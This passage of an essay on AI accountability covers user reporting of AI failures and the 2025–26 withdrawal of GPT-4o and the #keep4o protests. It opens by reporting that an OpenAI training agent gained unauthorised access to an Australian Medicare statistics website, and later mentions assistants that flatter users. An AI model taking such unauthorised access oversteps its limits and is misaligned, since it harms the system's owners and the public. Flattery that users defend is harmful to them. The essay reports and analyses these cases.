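Even an accurate disclosure is of little use to people who had to decide before it arrived. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that the company was using for internal training and evaluation gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The model was not a public product, so it had no users who might have noticed. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that the government's own systems also failed to detect the breach, so the public depended entirely on OpenAI to find and report it.

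Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of the dates from emails and messages that the government released to parliament in November.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the website | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
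| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public | 97 |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes its own account | 101 |

The longest delay came before OpenAI knew about the breach. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the company found it only because another incident in July prompted a review of earlier activity. It then took about four weeks to notify the Australian authorities, which it did through a general email address. This delay is harder to excuse, because OpenAI could have sent a short warning before it finished investigating. The government took another two weeks to go public, as the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) confirms. It spent some of that time checking that the report was true. OpenAI apologised for its response in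 *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

If someone had asked Australians in August whether OpenAI should be allowed to train agents with access to the open internet, they would have answered without knowing one of the most relevant facts, which the company already knew.

### Who goes unheard

Comparing notes works best among large groups of users. Suppose 10,000 speakers of a language use the assistant that gives dangerous medical advice. If each has 500 conversations, together they encounter the failure about 500 times. If one case in 100 leads to a post, five posts appear, perhaps on five different sites. At the same rates, a million users would produce 500 posts. Each user in the smaller group faces the same risk, but the group is much less likely to recognise it.

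Some errors are also invisible to anyone who doesn't know the language. In one of Shen's cases, a computer engineer noticed that Google Translate turned the Persian word for "condolences" into the English "congratulations" in messages to people from certain countries, such as Lebanon. Fixing a problem in one language may not fix it in others. Google announced in 2020 that its translation software would stop assigning stereotyped pronouns to people in various jobs, but in 2021 users found the same bias in other languages. Companies should therefore repeat a test in every language they offer, and pay native speakers to look for problems where few users are likely to report them.

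In other cases the victims never learn that they were harmed. A job applicant can't see how the software scored other people, and a man whose sister discusses his illness with a chatbot may not know that it keeps notes on him. People who enjoy a chatbot's flattery may defend it even though it harms them. Nobody complains about these harms, so forums that collect complaints miss them. Finding them takes deliberate comparisons, such as sending an employer's software pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name.

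Users can also find patterns that aren't there. Suppose a million people each have ten conversations a week with an assistant, and one conversation in ten is disappointing. By chance alone, about 1,600 of them will have a week in which at least half their conversations disappoint. If they all post that the assistant has suddenly got worse, it will look as though the company has secretly changed it. Companies sometimes change models without announcing it, so dismissing these users would be a mistake. They could settle the matter by asking the same set of questions every week and publishing the results even when nothing has changed.

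Requiring a majority of users to agree with a complaint, as a guard against loud minorities, can hide the bias that a test is meant to find. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports this problem from interviews with 12 people from nine technology companies who had involved users in testing. If an assistant misunderstands a dialect that two of 100 testers speak, the other 98 may honestly report that it works well. The merits of the two testers' complaint do not depend on how many others share it or how loudly they complain, so it should be checked with more speakers of that dialect.

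The same interviews help explain why companies may ignore good reports. Staff described worries about bad publicity and legal risk, and a profit motive that worked against protecting marginalised groups. But some wanted users' reports because the evidence helped them argue for fairness work inside their companies. A report that seems to get no response may therefore still be useful to someone there. Outsiders could more easily tell whether reports were useful if companies published how many they had received about each kind of failure, how long they took to investigate, and what they changed.

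## The withdrawal of GPT-4o as a test case

When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users could see for themselves that the model was gone from their menus, but they learned from each other how many of them minded. Their protest led OpenAI to restore the model for six months before removing it again.

### Two removals

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe GPT-5 as the new default for all logged-in users. A spokesperson said GPT-5 would replace every other model so that people would not have to pick one for each task, according to VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more*. Customers on the Enterprise and Edu plans could keep the old models for 60 days. All other ChatGPT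 users lost them as soon as GPT-5 reached their accounts, with "no deprecation period at all" (Willison, 2025). Developers kept their access through the API.

The next day Sam Altman said that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. By 12 August it was back in the menu for all paying users, and he promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again. The cheapest plan listed in VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* cost $20 a month, so people who had used GPT-4o for free now had to pay for it.

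On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using it until 3 April in Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose. For everyone else, old conversations continued with a newer model, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers could still use GPT-4o, but Wu reports that on 17 February OpenAI withdrew the API version that matched the one in ChatGPT. The newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024, so even developers could no longer use quite the same model.

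Fifteen days was not much notice. In May 2026 OpenAI gave users 90 days' notice before retiring o3 and 30 days before retiring GPT-4.5, although few people used either.

### What the protesters said

Two studies have analysed posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English posts by 381 accounts, from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two people read every post and applied ten labels, such as treating the model as a companion. The study then used lists of phrases to find posts about lost choice and about rights. Wu collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026, and used the language model GPT-4o mini to sort them by main theme, reasons for keeping GPT-4o and demands. About 57,000 were clear enough to sort.

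The table gives each complaint as a share of all posts in Lai's sample and of all sortable posts in Wu's. One post can count towards several complaints.

| Complaint | Lai | Wu |
|---|---|---|
| Lost help with work and other tasks | 4% | 5% |
| Lost companionship or emotional support | 27% | 15% |
| Lost choice | 5% | 10% |
| Too little notice, or an unfair transition | Not counted | 6% |

The categories do not match exactly. Wu's figure for lost work includes a shared history of working with the model, and the figure for notice includes complaints that the replacement was inadequate. Lai reports a higher figure, 13 per cent, for "instrumental dependency", but most of those posts concerned feeling respected or understood. Fewer than 4 per cent of all posts mentioned productivity or automating tasks.

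These complaints call for different remedies. One user in Lai's sample had relied on GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and objected to losing it without warning. With a few months' notice, that person could perhaps have rebuilt the work around another model. Another user, who had named a companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Advance notice would not have prevented that loss.

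Users' rights and the governance of AI were the main subject of 9.7 per cent of the posts Wu could sort. About 16 per cent of the posts in Lai's sample used the language of rights, choice or consent. Among posts that said OpenAI had "forced" or "imposed" the change, just over half did (16 of 31). Lai suggests that losing the choice of model turned private grievances into a protest about rights. This is plausible, but 31 posts are very few, and someone who says a company forced a change on her is already close to complaining about her rights.

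Many protesters wanted more than the old model. Among the posts in Wu's sample that made a demand, 46 per cent asked OpenAI to explain itself, disclose changes or take responsibility, slightly more than the 42 per cent that asked for access to GPT-4o. Only 1 per cent asked for compensation or similar redress.

All these percentages are rough. Lai's two readers agreed on 95 per cent of their decisions, but mostly because many labels rarely applied. They scored about 0.5 out of 1, which is moderate, on a measure that discounts chance agreement. Wu has checked the sorting of reasons against one human reader, on 200 posts, but has not yet checked the themes or demands.

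### Whether later models had lost their empathy

A common complaint was that newer models were cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this with 14 scripted conversations, each with ten messages from an invented user, such as a lonely retiree or a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm. GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini each went through every conversation five times, producing 2,100 replies in total. All three had the same short instructions to be warm, helpful and honest about their limitations.

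A language model then scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six measures. Empathy meant recognising and validating the user's feelings. Crisis detection meant noticing signs of danger and responding suitably, and advice safety meant avoiding harmful advice and leaving professional matters to professionals.

| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
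| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy could be due to chance (*p* = 0.115), but there were real differences on the other two measures, with GPT-5-mini better at crisis detection and GPT-4o better at advice safety. When the 17-year-old began to describe their distress, GPT-4o's score for crisis detection fell to 3.6, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8. In a conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for advice safety and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

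Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in caution for a loss of empathy. They suggest that GPT-4o was less consistent, so it sometimes gave strikingly sensitive replies that people remembered. The evidence for this explanation is thin. GPT-4o's empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's, and o4-mini's varied more than either, yet o4-mini inspired no comparable movement. Keeman and Keeman reply that people didn't notice o4-mini's variation because it was mainly a model for developers.

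The test also has more basic limits. GPT-5-mini is a smaller version of GPT-5, so the results may not apply to the larger models that replaced GPT-4o for paying users. The researchers tested the models through the API, where Kirgis and colleagues had found that GPT-4o behaved quite differently than on ChatGPT's website. They also told every model to be warm, which could hide a difference in how warm the models are without that instruction. No human checked the scores, and the scoring software belongs to Michael Keeman's own company. Averages close to 9 out of 10 left little room for one model to score higher than another.

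The protesters were right that something had changed. OpenAI accepted that some of them preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth", and says their feedback shaped the personality of later models. The protesters were also right that choosing GPT-4o did not guarantee getting it. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could move an emotional conversation to a different model from the one the user had picked.

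They were probably wrong if they meant that newer models had become worse at recognising feelings, and they were wrong to treat GPT-4o's warmth as a sign that it would notice when someone was in danger. The test could not show whether GPT-5 felt colder to someone who had talked to GPT-4o every day for a year, because its invented users had no such history and could not react to the models' replies. A better test would let real users talk to both models without knowing which was which.

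### Whom the protesters spoke for

ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, so the 6,270 accounts in Wu's sample were about seven in every million users. Just ten accounts produced 28 per cent of the posts in Lai's sample. Altman evidently thought most users felt differently, since he promised GPT-5 a new personality that would be "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o", according to BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models*.

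OpenAI gave a more useful figure in January 2026, when it said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The figure probably understates the model's appeal, because free users could not choose it. If it covers all users and, say, one in 20 of them paid, 2 per cent of paying users chose GPT-4o each day. If 400 million people opened ChatGPT in a day, 400,000 of them chose GPT-4o.

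The protesters therefore did not speak for users at large and could not refuse on everyone's behalf. But a person who has been wronged can complain without a majority behind her. The hashtag also let people see that others objected, and that those others could see it too. The 500 silent users of the flattering assistant had no such shared knowledge. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes that accused OpenAI of a "bait-and-switch".

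A protest like this is a form of collective refusal, but much weaker than a patient's refusal. The protesters could only give OpenAI a reason to change its mind. It did so in August 2025 but not in February 2026, when the number of posts peaked.

They could also leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice", and both studies use his distinction. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* suggests that some people did leave in August. But only 2 per cent of the posts Wu could sort were mainly about alternatives. Someone who believed her companion existed only in GPT-4o could not find him at a competitor, so threatening to leave was little use to her.

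### Whether OpenAI needed permission

OpenAI probably did not need its users' permission to stop running GPT-4o, since it is hard to see why it would have had a general duty to continue. A baker likewise does not need his customers' permission to stop making rye bread. If every user could veto a withdrawal, a company would have to devote staff and computers to an old model for as long as one person objected. A patient's refusal stops other people from doing something to her, but it does not oblige anyone to keep providing a service.

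OpenAI did have narrower duties. Altman had promised plenty of notice, and people could reasonably plan around that promise. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Timeline of events regarding the removal and brief return of GPT-4o*, claims that customer support confirmed in writing in June 2025 that no existing models would disappear when GPT-5 arrived. Nobody seems to have verified this, but if it is true, OpenAI owed that customer at least a warning. A user could have consented to release OpenAI from such a promise. Without her consent, breaking it wronged her, even if OpenAI was entitled to retire the model eventually.

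Some people would say that the protesters' attachment weakens their claim. GPT-4o had a history of flattering people, most obviously after the April 2025 update, and a user who has grown fond of an agreeable model may be a poor judge of whether it is good for her. Keeman and Keeman mention a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. If attachment alone gave people a right to a product, companies would also have an incentive to make their products as hard to give up as possible.

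This is a good reason to doubt that the protesters' wishes showed what was best for them, but not to ignore the harm of removing the model overnight. OpenAI could foresee that people who relied on GPT-4o for emotional support would suffer when it disappeared, and it had earned money from their subscriptions. Users' attachment does not give them a right to keep a model forever, but it strengthens their claim to have it withdrawn carefully. Similarly, a therapist's patients cannot forbid her to retire, but because they depend on her, she should tell them before she leaves.

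### OpenAI's reasons and the users' reasons

In January 2026 OpenAI gave three reasons for retiring GPT-4o: few people still chose it, newer models offered the warmth and creative help its users had asked for, and retiring old models let the company concentrate on the ones most people use. The protesters mainly disputed the second reason. In Wu's sample, 28 per cent of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o said that nothing else was equivalent. Both sides could be right, because a replacement can be better for most people but worse for a few, and average scores would not show this.

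Safety would have been a stronger reason, but OpenAI's notice did not mention it. According to Wu, the company had said in August 2025 that GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. A member of its technical staff later called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon, in a since-deleted post. The empathy test gives the safety concern some support, because GPT-4o was worse at noticing a crisis, though it was also less likely to give risky advice.

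A serious danger can justify removing a product immediately, without its users' consent, as when a manufacturer recalls a faulty car. But OpenAI kept selling access to GPT-4o for six months and let business customers keep it for seven weeks after other users lost it, so it apparently did not consider the danger an emergency. If safety contributed to the decision, OpenAI should have said so and published its evidence. Users who thought their preference for the model was harmless could then have weighed their loss against the risk to someone in crisis.

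### What other procedures would have changed

Two weeks' notice in August 2025 would have let people save their conversations and finish their projects. Lai quotes a user who regretted having no chance to say goodbye to a companion called Hugh. But the February protest followed an advance announcement, so notice did not satisfy people who objected to losing the model at all. Notice also does little for someone who opens ChatGPT once a month and misses the announcement.

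If OpenAI had consulted a range of users before launching GPT-5, it could have learned about their creative work and their liking for GPT-4o's manner without their having to protest. It might then have given GPT-5 a warmer personality or kept GPT-4o available from the start. Consulting only subscribers would have left out free users, and even consulting all users would have left out the relatives of people who confide in a chatbot when they are in danger. Those relatives may have the best reason to want a model that notices the danger.

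Paying users in effect got a transition period from August to February, which gave businesses time to adapt, but free users got none. For people who had lost a companion, six more months might have eased the parting or deepened the attachment. Neither study followed individuals long enough to show which.

Some protesters wanted a more permanent arrangement. In Wu's sample, 976 posts asked OpenAI to preserve GPT-4o or let people run it independently, for example by publishing its weights. If OpenAI had published the weights, it could have stopped offering the model without preventing everyone else from using it. But it would have been unable to correct the model's failures in a crisis, and people without suitable hardware would have needed another company to run it for them.

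GPT-4o would almost certainly have lost a vote of all users, and by 999 to 1 if everyone had voted for the model they used that day. Such a vote gives someone who would barely notice the change as much say as someone who would lose a daily companion. Suppose that in a group of 1,000, one person would lose 200 units of well-being without GPT-4o, while each of the others would gain 0.1 from the resources its removal frees. Removing it would leave the group about 100 units worse off, yet 99.9 per cent would vote for removal. If only GPT-4o's users could vote, they would presumably keep it, but the other subscribers who help pay for it would have no say.
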